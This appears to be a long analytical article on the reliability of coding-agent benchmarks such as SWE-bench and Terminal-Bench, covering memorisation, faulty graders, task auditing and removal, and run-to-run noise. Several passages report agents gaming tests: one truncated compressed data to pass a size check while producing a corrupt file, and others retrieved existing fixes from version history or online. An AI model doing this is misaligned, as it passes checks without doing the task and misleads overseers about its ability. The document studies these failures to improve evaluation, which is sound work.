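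OpenAI looked for memorised solutions directly by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about each Verified task. GPT-5 was given the task and the reference patch and had 15 turns to elicit details. Another model checked that its prompts had not revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of one task's description and patch word for word from the task's ID alone. Such tests can prove that a model was trained on a particular solution, but not how often it passed tasks by using memorised solutions.

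The evidence of memorisation is weaker on Pro, where the same test found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. *AgentSeal*, an audit of publicly available material, found 148 cases in which anyone could read the hidden test code in the original pull request, but it did not show that any model had used that code. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about memorisation when reporting Pro scores in their launch announcements.

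Some agents also found existing fixes in the project's version history or online, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents.

Nobody has measured how much each of these routes contributed to the 80.3%. Memory is the most troubling one for comparisons between models, because it helps most on tasks with unfair tests. As scores rise and only the flawed tasks remain unsolved, further gains depend increasingly on what a model saw in training.

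### Datacurve's audit and its rival benchmark

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro and released a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

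| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| False negatives | 24% | 1.1% |

It is unclear what these figures are percentages of. VentureBeat writes that Pro's graders "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time", which describes a rate among correct patches. But it also adds the two figures to report that about a third of all verdicts were wrong, which makes sense only if both are shares of all runs. Datacurve's summary gives slightly different numbers, "8% false positives and 25% false negatives". This wording fits shares of all runs somewhat better but is still ambiguous.

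The two readings lead to very different conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that Pro's tests accepted half of the runs:

| If the figures are | Wrong verdicts | True score | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shares of all runs | 32.5% | 65.5% | 25% | 37% | 0.39 |
| rates among wrong and correct patches | 18% | 61.5% | 8.5% | 24% | 0.68 |

The grader would shrink the true gap between two models by about 60% under the first reading and by about a third under the second. Both readings imply that Pro understates what the models can do. If the figures are separate rates among wrong patches and among correct patches, the total error cannot exceed 24%, so a headline figure of 32% would be wrong.

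The effective sample on Pro is also smaller than 900, because the 900 runs come from 30 tasks and a test that rejects one correct patch will often reject others. If each task's tests rejected either all correct patches or none, a rate of 24% would correspond to about seven of the 30 tasks, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 40%.

Datacurve's findings also call for caution because it gains if people lose confidence in Pro and adopt DeepSWE. It did publish the tasks, the runs and the harness, so others can check its work. However, the judge was a language model, and VentureBeat notes that independent researchers still needed to reproduce the results.

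### Problems with DeepSWE

DeepSWE avoids some of the causes of mismatch by design. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects, with solutions that were never added to those projects. Its handwritten graders check what the software does rather than how it is implemented. The reference solutions average 668 added lines, compared with 120 in Pro, while the prompts are less than half as long as Pro's.

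Writing tasks from scratch does not guarantee that the graders work. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran all 113 reference solutions against their own tests. At first they all failed because Kim's machine lacked a software component that the harness needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the cause was a faulty task, a flaky test or a change in the projects' dependencies.

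Two weeks later, Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which fixed problems with changed dependencies, removed flaky tests, and moved grading to a clean environment separate from the agent's. Datacurve tested ten configurations on both versions. Most scores changed by less than four points, but one rose by 9.1. Because several things changed at once, these differences don't show how much the faulty tests had affected scores.

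In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more serious faults. In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked that one piece of compressed data was smaller than another, but not that it could be decompressed. An agent cut off the end of its data to make it shorter, and the patch passed even though the file was corrupt. In another task, the prompt did not make clear how to handle a file name containing a colon. The reference solution handled that case, but many of the agents' patches did not, and no test covered it.

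### Too strict or too lenient?

OpenAI's audits identified tests that reject correct patches as the main problem. An independent review of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks in February 2026, done largely with Claude, instead found that lenient tests were the most common grading problem. One task asked for a way to register with only an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. The developers had probably edited the existing tests to fit a renamed or rearranged function and added no new ones. The review also found lists of requirements that went far beyond what the tests checked, so a patch could ignore many of them and still pass.

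In another of the 100 tasks, the test was wrong. The original developers had implemented an "is not one of" rule so that it behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark's tests were copied from theirs before they fixed the mistake. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return true. The test required false, so a correct patch would fail and one that repeated the developers' bug would pass.

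The audits disagree partly because they chose their tasks differently. OpenAI's review of Verified started from tasks that a model kept failing, and its filter for Pro used records of failed attempts, so both were more likely to find strict tests than a random sample. Even within the Pro audit, OpenAI's engineers named low-coverage tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while its agents did so in 4.1%.

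Yao and colleagues examined only accepted runs, 4,487 of them across five benchmarks, including Verified, Pro and DeepSWE. An agent wrote new tests from the requirements in the prompt, and a test counted only if the reference patch passed it and a second agent agreed that the prompt required the behaviour it tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the accepted runs were wrong. Datacurve's results imply a much lower rate for Pro, between 7% and 17% if the tests accepted half of all runs. But the 34.4% is for all five benchmarks combined, and Yao and colleagues searched each patch for faults by running new tests.

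The number of tasks with faulty tests also differs from the number of wrong verdicts, because a lenient test causes an error only when the patch is wrong, and an overly strict test only when the patch is correct. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have tests that accept every patch and 15 have tests that reject every patch. A model that writes correct patches for 80% of each group would receive six false positives and 12 false negatives, so the lenient tests would cause half as many wrong verdicts as the strict ones despite being twice as common.

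## How scores change when flawed tasks are removed or repaired

After an audit, a benchmark's maintainers can drop the flawed tasks or repair them. Dropping tasks takes little work because the old verdicts on the remaining tasks still count, while repair takes expert work and often requires rerunning the models. Both tend to raise scores, but a rise after repair is much stronger evidence that the old tests were rejecting correct outputs.

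### An agent that looks for flawed tasks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) introduced Auto Benchmark Audit in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. One AI agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task's prompt, tests and reference answer are stored. A second agent checks those files for mismatches. It sees only the task in static mode, but in trajectory mode it also reads recorded attempts and test results, which can reveal problems that appear only when the code runs. A static audit costs about 60 cents per task.

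To rate a problem, the auditor imagines giving the prompt, but not the tests, to five competent developers:

- Severity 0 means that the prompt is clear and the tests are fair. A clear task that is very hard also gets a 0.
- Severity 1, or minor, means that a developer could work out what the tests want, for instance from documentation, but some would choose another reasonable reading and fail.
- Severity 2, or major, means that the prompt omits something no expertise could supply, or that the tests check something other than what it asks for.

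Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal, includes a task with a major flaw. The agent must set up a virtual machine that runs Windows 3.11 and accepts keyboard input from a program. The test sends its keystrokes through a socket at a specific file path, but the prompt doesn't give that path.

The static audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. Mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) had the lowest rates of major issues, while medicine and safety were above 40%. The overall rate is a poor guide to any one benchmark, because the auditor found major issues in nearly every task of a few benchmarks but in none of 60 AIME problems.

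On SWE-bench Pro, static mode found major issues in 85 of the 731 public tasks (12%), far fewer than the roughly 30% that OpenAI judged broken. Static mode therefore either misses many flaws or uses a stricter definition.

Wang and colleagues checked the trajectory mode against 21 defects they extracted from fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed for 22 tasks. The audit found 14 of the defects, a strict recall of 66.7%, and nearly matched three more. Those 14 matches were among 24 findings, so its strict precision was 58.3%. This precision is a lower bound because the maintainers had not listed every defect. When people reviewed 11 findings on seven other tasks, they fully confirmed eight. The maintainers had also used AI agents to look for defects, so both searches may have missed the same kinds of defects.

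### What removal did to the scores

According to the abstract, removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The abstract does not specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points, or which severity levels were removed. The appendix labels the changes as percentage points and gives scores under two rules. The averages in this table cover the 15 leading entries the appendix lists under each rule.

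| Tasks removed | SWE-bench Verified: top entry | Average rise | Terminal-Bench 2: top entry | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | – | 82.2% | – |
| Major issues only | 84.1% | 4.9 points | 87.7% | 6.4 points |
| Major and minor issues | 90.8% | 11.8 points | 90.8% | 10.7 points |

The figures in the abstract almost certainly come from the wider rule. Removing only the tasks with major issues from SWE-bench Verified raised none of the 15 entries' scores by more than 5.3 points, so an average gain of 9.9 points across all entries is hardly possible.

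The rule for removing tasks matters because a competent developer can, by definition, solve a task with only minor issues. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the rise in scores comes from removing such tasks.

### Why scores rise even when the flags are wrong

Suppose all 100 tasks in a benchmark are sound. A model solves 70 of the 80 easier tasks and 5 of the 20 hardest, for a score of 75%. If an auditor wrongly flags the 20 hardest as flawed and removes them, the score rises by 12.5 points to 87.5% (70 of 80), even though the original grading contained no errors.

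In general, if s is the old score, r is the share of tasks removed and q is the model's pass rate on those tasks, then

rise = r(s − q) / (1 − r)

The formula contains nothing about flaws. Any set of tasks with a below-average pass rate will raise the score when it goes.

The tasks flagged in SWE-bench Verified had a low pass rate. The scores in the appendix imply that the wider rule removed roughly 100 of the 500 tasks and that the leading agent had passed about a third of these, compared with 91% of the rest. Flawed tests would produce this pattern, but so would an auditor that tends to mistake hard tasks for flawed ones.

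The risk is greater in trajectory mode, which Wang and colleagues used for the re-scoring, because the auditor can see which attempts failed. In this mode it flagged nearly twice as many tasks in SWE-bench Verified as in static mode, where it flagged 57. Some of the extra flags are surely right, since recorded runs contain real evidence. People fully confirmed 92% of the 25 major findings they checked from trajectory mode, but they did not check its minor findings, which account for most of the rise.

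Wang and colleagues tested whether the auditor simply flags whatever agents fail. Agents had passed a fair number of the flagged tasks, so it does not. But the flagged tasks may still have been harder than average for reasons other than their flaws.

A useful control would remove the same number of unflagged tasks, matched for difficulty by a measure that does not depend on model results, such as developers' estimates of how long each task would take. Matching tasks by how often models passed them would not work for the average score, because the formula gives the same rise for both sets. If removing flagged tasks raised scores more than removing unflagged tasks with the same time estimates, the flaws would be the likely reason for the difference. Ideally, the flags would also come from static mode, so that the auditor could not know which tasks models had failed. The study includes no such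 control.

When OpenAI selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the selected tasks, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose within bands of estimated working time, which would not have happened if the selection had only favoured easy tasks. The rise was clearest in the two easiest bands, which contained the most tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's audit likewise found a large gap between flagged and unflagged tasks at every level of difficulty. Flawed tests therefore probably account for part of the rise after removal, but nobody has measured how much.

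### Repairing 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench

Repair avoids much of this problem because a hard task stays in the benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Terminal-Bench 2.0 became version 2.1. Reviewers and AI models had checked the 89 tasks before release, but the maintainers later found defects in 28, some of which had more than one kind. In 16 tasks, the instructions and tests did not match. Twelve had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page. Eight had problems with their environment, usually too little time or memory.

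The maintainers found the defects through users' reports and a team of agents. One agent gathered evidence, another proposed a diagnosis, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. People made the final decision. The agents flagged 35 tasks, of which the maintainers repaired 20, giving a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% against the final list of repairs. Automatically dropping every flagged task would have removed 15 tasks that the maintainers left alone and kept eight that they repaired.

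The repairs fixed tests that rejected correct solutions and tests that accepted wrong ones. One task asks for a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program. The old test also required that the folder contain no other file, which the prompt did not say, so an agent that left a compiled copy of its program there would fail. After the repair, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. In another task, a faulty build had left the test without the data it needed for comparison, and the test accepted wrong outputs. After that repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

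A mismatch between a task's instructions and its test can be fixed by changing either one. In its earlier corrected version, the Chinese AI company Z.ai edited the instructions to state what the test checks. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. They argue that spelling out the test's requirements gives away part of the solution and makes the task easier than its author intended.

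They then ran 19 agents on both versions. The abstract reports that accuracy rose by "over 10 percentage points", which describes only the largest gains. The biggest was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code (Terminal-Bench release note, 2026). The average pass rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds only about 4 points to a score over all 89 tasks. Five tasks contributed more than 3 of those points.

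The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Buchanan and colleagues point out that most of the repaired tasks are hard, so a weak agent gains little from them. That explains a small gain but not a loss, which could have come from stricter tests or from chance, since every agent made fresh attempts.

Even after repair, agents passed fewer than half of their attempts at these 28 tasks. This makes it possible to see how far removal can overshoot. Suppose an agent passes 65% of the other 61 tasks and has average results on the 28:

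| | Score |
|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 55.4% |
| The 28 tasks repaired | 59.7% |
| The 28 tasks removed | 65.0% |

Removal raises this agent's score by more than twice as much as repair, even though all 28 flagged tasks are flawed. The extra 5 points come from removing tasks that are hard as well as flawed. The same effect may explain much of the gap between the average rises of 9.6 points after removal and about 4 points after repair, although the two studies covered different agents and partly different tasks.

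Repairing tasks can also introduce faults, especially when a model does the repairing. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote flawed questions from a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the revised questions had a new flaw. Buchanan's team reran the reference solution after each proposed repair, which catches tests that reject that solution but not tests that accept incorrect solutions.

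### Why one study found a stable order and the other did not

The order of the 19 agents barely changed when the maintainers repaired Terminal-Bench, and no agent moved more than three places. The rank correlation between the two versions, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979).

Large changes in score and a stable order are compatible because a repair that makes a task solvable helps most agents that can do it. The new scores roughly follow the line

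new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

Along the line, an agent at 50% would move to 54.1%, and one at 70% would move to 74.9%. The ranking can change only if agents' scores depart from the line. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code ended up more than 7 points above it and climbed three places.

A correlation of 0.958 is compatible with many small changes in rank. The correlation would have the same value if 12 of the 19 agents each moved two places and the others stayed put. A high correlation is also more likely when the agents differ widely in ability, as they did here.

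Wang and colleagues instead looked at leaderboards where many scores are close together. Under the wider rule on SWE-bench Verified, one entry went from 74.8% to 88.0% and rose eight places, while another went from 76.8% to 87.5% and fell eight. The second entry's 2-point lead over the first became a half-point deficit, which was enough to move both across half of the top 15 because so many other entries had similar scores. The top three entries kept their places. When only tasks with major issues were removed, most entries moved by no more than two places.

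Crowding does not fully explain how much scores rise when flagged tasks are removed. On Terminal-Bench 2, a harness called ForgeCode gained only 6 to 8 points from removal with each of three models, while another harness, Terminus-KIRA, gained about 13 with two of the same models. ForgeCode had therefore passed more of the flagged tasks, perhaps because it was better at guessing unstated requirements or better at hard tasks. Removing the tasks erases this difference without showing which explanation is right. Repairing them and running both harnesses again could show whether ForgeCode keeps its advantage.

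Removing tasks also changes the mix of difficulty, which can alter the gap between two models even if every verdict is correct. Sun, Yu and colleagues prove a limit on this effect in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026). They place tasks on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. If the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, and the new mix of tasks lies an average distance W from the old one, then the overall gap can change by at most L × W. For example, if L is 20 points and W is 0.1, the gap can change by at most 2 points, so two models more than 2 points apart keep their order.

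When near-tied models change order after tasks are removed, the change means little until it is compared with the effect of random removal. Zheng and Yang (2026) made this comparison in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, though they studied questions that favour particular families of models, not flawed ones. They kept the half of each benchmark that least favoured particular families, then drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix of topics and difficulty. On four of the five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of near-tied pairs from different families swapped places. With the random halves, the typical rate on those benchmarks was 11% to 25%, so a good deal of reordering happens by chance.

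Matching on pass rates works for rankings, though not for the average score, because two sets of equally hard tasks can still favour different models. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found that removing badly written questions from multiple-choice benchmarks changed the rankings more than removing questions at random. *Automated Benchmark Auditing* has no such comparison, so the changes in rank it reports may partly reflect the smaller number of tasks.

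Repairing flawed tasks can also change how methods rank. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a database-query benchmark in which this happened after the questions and reference queries were corrected.

### When old results remain valid

In release 4.0, Terminal-Bench uses its version number to show whether earlier results still count after a repair. The number has three parts, as in 4.0.0, and what users should do with their old results depends on which part changes.

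| What changed | Examples | What to do | Part of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that affects the agent's work | New tasks, corrected prompts, different tools, time or memory | Run the agents again | First |
| Only the grading | A strict test loosened, a loophole closed | Grade the old outputs again | Second |
| Neither | Documentation, a more reliable reference solution, a package fixed at one version | Keep the old results | Third |

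The rule works because an agent does not see the hidden tests, so changing them cannot change what it would have done. If its output files were saved, they can be regraded without running the agent again. Correcting the prompt requires a new run, because the agent might have written something else in response to the new version. Pinning a package to one version leaves earlier runs valid only if they used that version or one that behaves the same way.

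Terminal-Bench 2.1 would have needed a new first version number under this rule, because it changed the instructions of 11 tasks. For the task that combines C and Python, only the test changed, so regrading the old outputs would have been enough and would have avoided the chance variation from new attempts.

Release 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Only two of the eight had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. Two others were removed because models refused to do them, two because their solutions were public, and two because every current model solved them in all five attempts. Removing a task that every model passes lowers scores. For example, an agent that passes 34% of 74 tasks would drop to about 32% if two tasks it always passes were removed. A change in score between versions therefore does not by itself show whether the old tests were too strict or too lenient.

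### What to report with a filtered score

The same patches from the top agent on SWE-bench Verified score 79.2%, 84.1% or 90.8%, depending on which tasks count. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could inflate a score by selectively excluding flagged tasks. They released every finding with its evidence so that others can challenge it, instead of publishing a single "cleaned" leaderboard.

A filtered score should come with a list of the removed tasks, so that readers can apply the same filter to other models. Readers also need to know the rule for removing tasks, including the severity threshold, whether the auditor saw failed attempts, and whether the search also covered tasks that models passed, since removing only one kind of flaw can make a score less accurate. Uncertain cases are best kept separate, as in HLE-Verified, which sorts questions into verified, revised and uncertain.

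A company that chooses which tasks to drop after seeing its own model's failures can raise its own score more than its competitors', even if every task it drops is flawed. Setting the rule for dropping tasks before looking at the scores, and dropping the same tasks for every model, prevents this.

Finally, the report should give the score before and after filtering. With both scores and the number of tasks removed, a reader can use the formula above to work out how often the model passed those tasks.

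Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 tasks out of its runs of SWE-bench Verified. It says this would make a model's score 3.2 points too high if the model solved all the other tasks and none of the 16. It adds that at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them, so the real effect is probably much smaller.

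## Repeated runs: chance, timeouts and machine resources

A score can change between runs even when the tasks and tests stay the same. The model may write a different patch, the same patch may pass the tests in one run and fail them in another, or the machine may stop the agent before it finishes. An ordinary rerun mixes these causes, so measuring one requires holding the others fixed.

| What varies | What stays fixed | How to measure it |
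|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Tasks, harness and resource limits | Run the same agent many times |
| The verdict on one output | The patch | Grade a stored patch many times |
| The resources allowed | Model, harness and tasks | Run the agent under several sets of limits |

Running an agent again also reruns the tests, so results can vary because the agent's output changes or because the tests give a different verdict on the same output. Unstable verdicts seem to be rare on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the variation there comes from the agent's output.

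### One agent, ten scores

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested three open models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely token.

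The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B in one harness scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its usual temperature. A paper based on a single run, as most are, could have reported either figure.

Scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points. The abstract puts it above 1.5 points, but that is true of only some combinations. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change which token is most likely. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference can grow.

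In one Django task, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks at pass@1 in one harness. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. But the choice of harness can matter far more than chance. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in the other.

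### What 500 tasks can tell

For a single run with a score of 50% on 500 tasks, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022, or about 2.2 points

and the 95% interval is about ±4.4 points. This error has two sources, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates:

total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance between runs

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, all of the 2.2 points comes from luck in the attempts, and averaging enough runs would remove it. If the model instead always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, every run gives exactly 50%. A different set of 500 tasks could still give a different score, but repeating runs on the same tasks would not reveal that.

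Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. At that level, the choice of tasks contributes √(2.2² − 1.5²), or about 1.7 points. Averaging ten runs would cut the total error from 2.2 points to just over 1.7, and further runs would hardly help.

The error from the choice of tasks matters only when the score is used to judge an agent's general programming ability, rather than just its performance on these particular tasks. Wang criticises benchmark papers that calculate error bars from repeated runs alone, because readers usually take the score as evidence of general ability.

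Scores on small benchmarks have much larger standard errors. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a score of 50% from a single run has a standard error of about 6 points.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A comparison is sharper than the two separate error bars suggest if both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose they got these results on 500 tasks:

| | Model B solves it | Model B fails |
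|---|---|---|
| **Model A solves it** | 220 | 40 |
| **Model A fails** | 20 | 220 |

Model A scores 52% and model B scores 48%. If they had attempted different sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √2 × 2.2, or 3.2 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

But they agreed on 440 of the 500 tasks, and those tasks don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, the other 60 should split between them like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen less than 2% of the time. This result, from McNemar's test, is fairly strong evidence for model A. Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error of the gap from 3.2 points to 1.5.

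Some of the 60 disagreements will be due to chance, where one model happened to solve a task that either might have solved. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise. It helps little if each model consistently solves tasks that the other cannot, because those disagreements will recur in every run.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that luck between runs usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of tasks does. Averaging is therefore often worthwhile. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, with models that score around 50%, the smallest statistically significant gap is about:

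| | One run each | Mean of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks not paired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Tasks paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study needs nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain. Their calculation covers only variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent that improves on them would also be better on other tasks.

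### Can anyone order the top of the leaderboard?

In September 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the public SWE-bench leaderboards (*Coding Agents Have Converged*). The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Among the top 30 entries, none of the 29 pairs of neighbours differed significantly. Neighbours' totals typically differed by one task, although there were about 61 tasks that only one of the two had solved.

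The top systems mostly solve the same tasks. The top ten all solved 285 tasks and all failed another 51, which leaves 164 that can distinguish any of them. Dropping the tasks on which the leading systems all get the same result would make the leaderboard look more informative without adding evidence. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks on which the top 20 differed, the spread of the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still did not distinguish any system from the one ranked next to it.

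Even so, 194 of the 435 possible pairs in the top 30 differed significantly before any correction for multiple testing, and 41 did after a strict correction. The leader, which solved 396 tasks, was distinguishable from an entry that solved 378. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and entries of widely differing ability, the same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

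Each SWE-bench entry was a single run, so repeated runs might separate some of the others. The entries date from 2023 to 2025 and do not include the strongest current agents. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, reports a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring entries differed by no more than noise, even with at least five attempts per task.

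### Grading the same patch again

Measuring how often the tests themselves cause variation requires grading a fixed patch repeatedly. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, using 1,929 stored evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. They graded each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

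Only two of the 1,929 verdicts were unstable, both on the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx, so the flaky tests and the shortage of processor time had almost no effect. But the patches came from only three Python projects, and other projects may have flakier tests.

More verdicts had changed since the original evaluation. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six new verdicts agreed with one another but not with the stored one:

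- Nine came from two Sphinx tasks whose tests fetch a web page. The original grader had network access and the new one did not.
- Seven came from an Astropy task whose list of required tests had since been revised.
- Seven came from a Django task and remain unexplained. They did not recur on a second machine.

Rebuilding the containers, the packaged environments in which the tests run, changed 16 verdicts, or 0.8%. The same version of the agent still ranked first, because it led by 13 tasks.

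A test that needs the internet can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a pair of coding models, lists repairs its team made before running SWE-bench Verified. Eight tasks from the Requests library call httpbin.org, which can return errors when many tests contact it at once, so the team ran a local substitute. Another task relied on a page at w3.org that had begun blocking access.

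Outside software can also change after a benchmark's release. One Astropy task used a version of the packaging tool setuptools that printed a deprecation warning, and the warning made the grader mark the task as failed. Installing an older version fixed the problem.

Some tests depend on the current date. A test that requires 1 January 2025 to be in the future passed before that date but fails now. Setting the container's clock to a fixed date prevents this.

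Running the reference patch exposes many such faults before they affect any model's score. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a home-built grader for SWE-bench rejected the reference patch on 23 of 50 tasks. Nine of the 23 came from Django and SymPy, whose own test commands the grader did not use.

The check can miss faults that affect only other solutions. To avoid network failures, some graders work offline with a stored copy of the packages that the reference patch needs. If a model reasonably chooses another version of a package, that version is unavailable. Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a store for 11 tasks where they expected trouble. The reference patch passed on all 11, but the grader rejected six of 15 patches that the official tests had accepted. All six passed once the packages they needed were available. The tasks were hand-picked, so this 40% rejection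 rate does not estimate how common the problem is. SWE-bench Pro's simpler offline option rejected none of the 59 accepted patches whose grading it could have affected, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a rate of nearly 5%.

### A brief spike in memory

The resources allowed while the model works on a task affect scores much more than those allowed during grading, at least in the experiments so far. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same harness and tasks. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than with the strictest limits.

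Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the memory a container is guaranteed and another for the limit at which the container is killed. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount. Suppose that amount is 4 gigabytes, and an agent's program normally uses 3 but needs 4.2 for a second while compiling. The software kills the container during that second. The official leaderboard used a system that let containers briefly exceed the recommended amount.

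The effect of extra headroom depended on how much there was:

| Change in limits | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to three times as much | 5.8% → 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| From three times as much to no cap | 2.1% → 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented spurious crashes. The score barely changed because most of the agents that had crashed were not heading toward a correct solution.

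Beyond that, the tasks became easier. Crashes fell by 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so more than 2 points of the gain must have come from something other than avoided crashes. The agents could use methods that the limits had ruled out. For example, one task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which under tight limits exhausts the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less memory.

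The boundary at three times the recommended amount is approximate. Scores below it still differed by nearly 2 points, and although this difference was not statistically significant, the true effect may not be zero. The boundary will also vary between benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed amount of machine resources and the hard limit, and setting them far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels agree within noise. Until benchmarks do this, it advises scepticism about score gaps under 3 points between agents whose setups are not documented and matched. Setups do differ in practice; the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, for example, gave every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task 3 hours, 32 processors and 48 gigabytes of memory.

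### Running out of time

Time limits had an even larger effect in some comparisons. When Buchanan and colleagues ran agents on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. The share was 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI.

At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own. Allowing up to 32 times the original limit closed that gap, and reduced the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's apparent advantage therefore came from speed rather than from solving tasks that Terminus-2 could not. A time limit is legitimate if the benchmark should measure speed, among other things, as a programming contest does, but scores at a single time limit do not show how much of a difference comes from speed.

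The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's approach to set new time and resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that left the scores unchanged. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration experiments. Every task now has an 8-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach.

Justin Bauer, a Terminal-Bench reviewer at the data company Snorkel AI, explains that the change had to cover the whole benchmark because only agents' behaviour across the full set showed that they had failed some tasks in version 3.0 because the budget was too small. Bauer also ran reference solutions in parallel and one after another, which exposed failures that a single clean run had missed.

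Generous limits make the score depend less on the machine, but they also stop rewarding agents that work efficiently. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output length limit, so even generous limits do not affect every model equally.

### How to record a crash

Some runs will still end without a usable verdict, and the rule for recording them can change the score. Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks. It passes 54 and fails 36, and the other ten runs crash.

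| Treatment of the ten crashes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 54/100 | 54% |
| Leave them out as missing | 54/90 | 60% |
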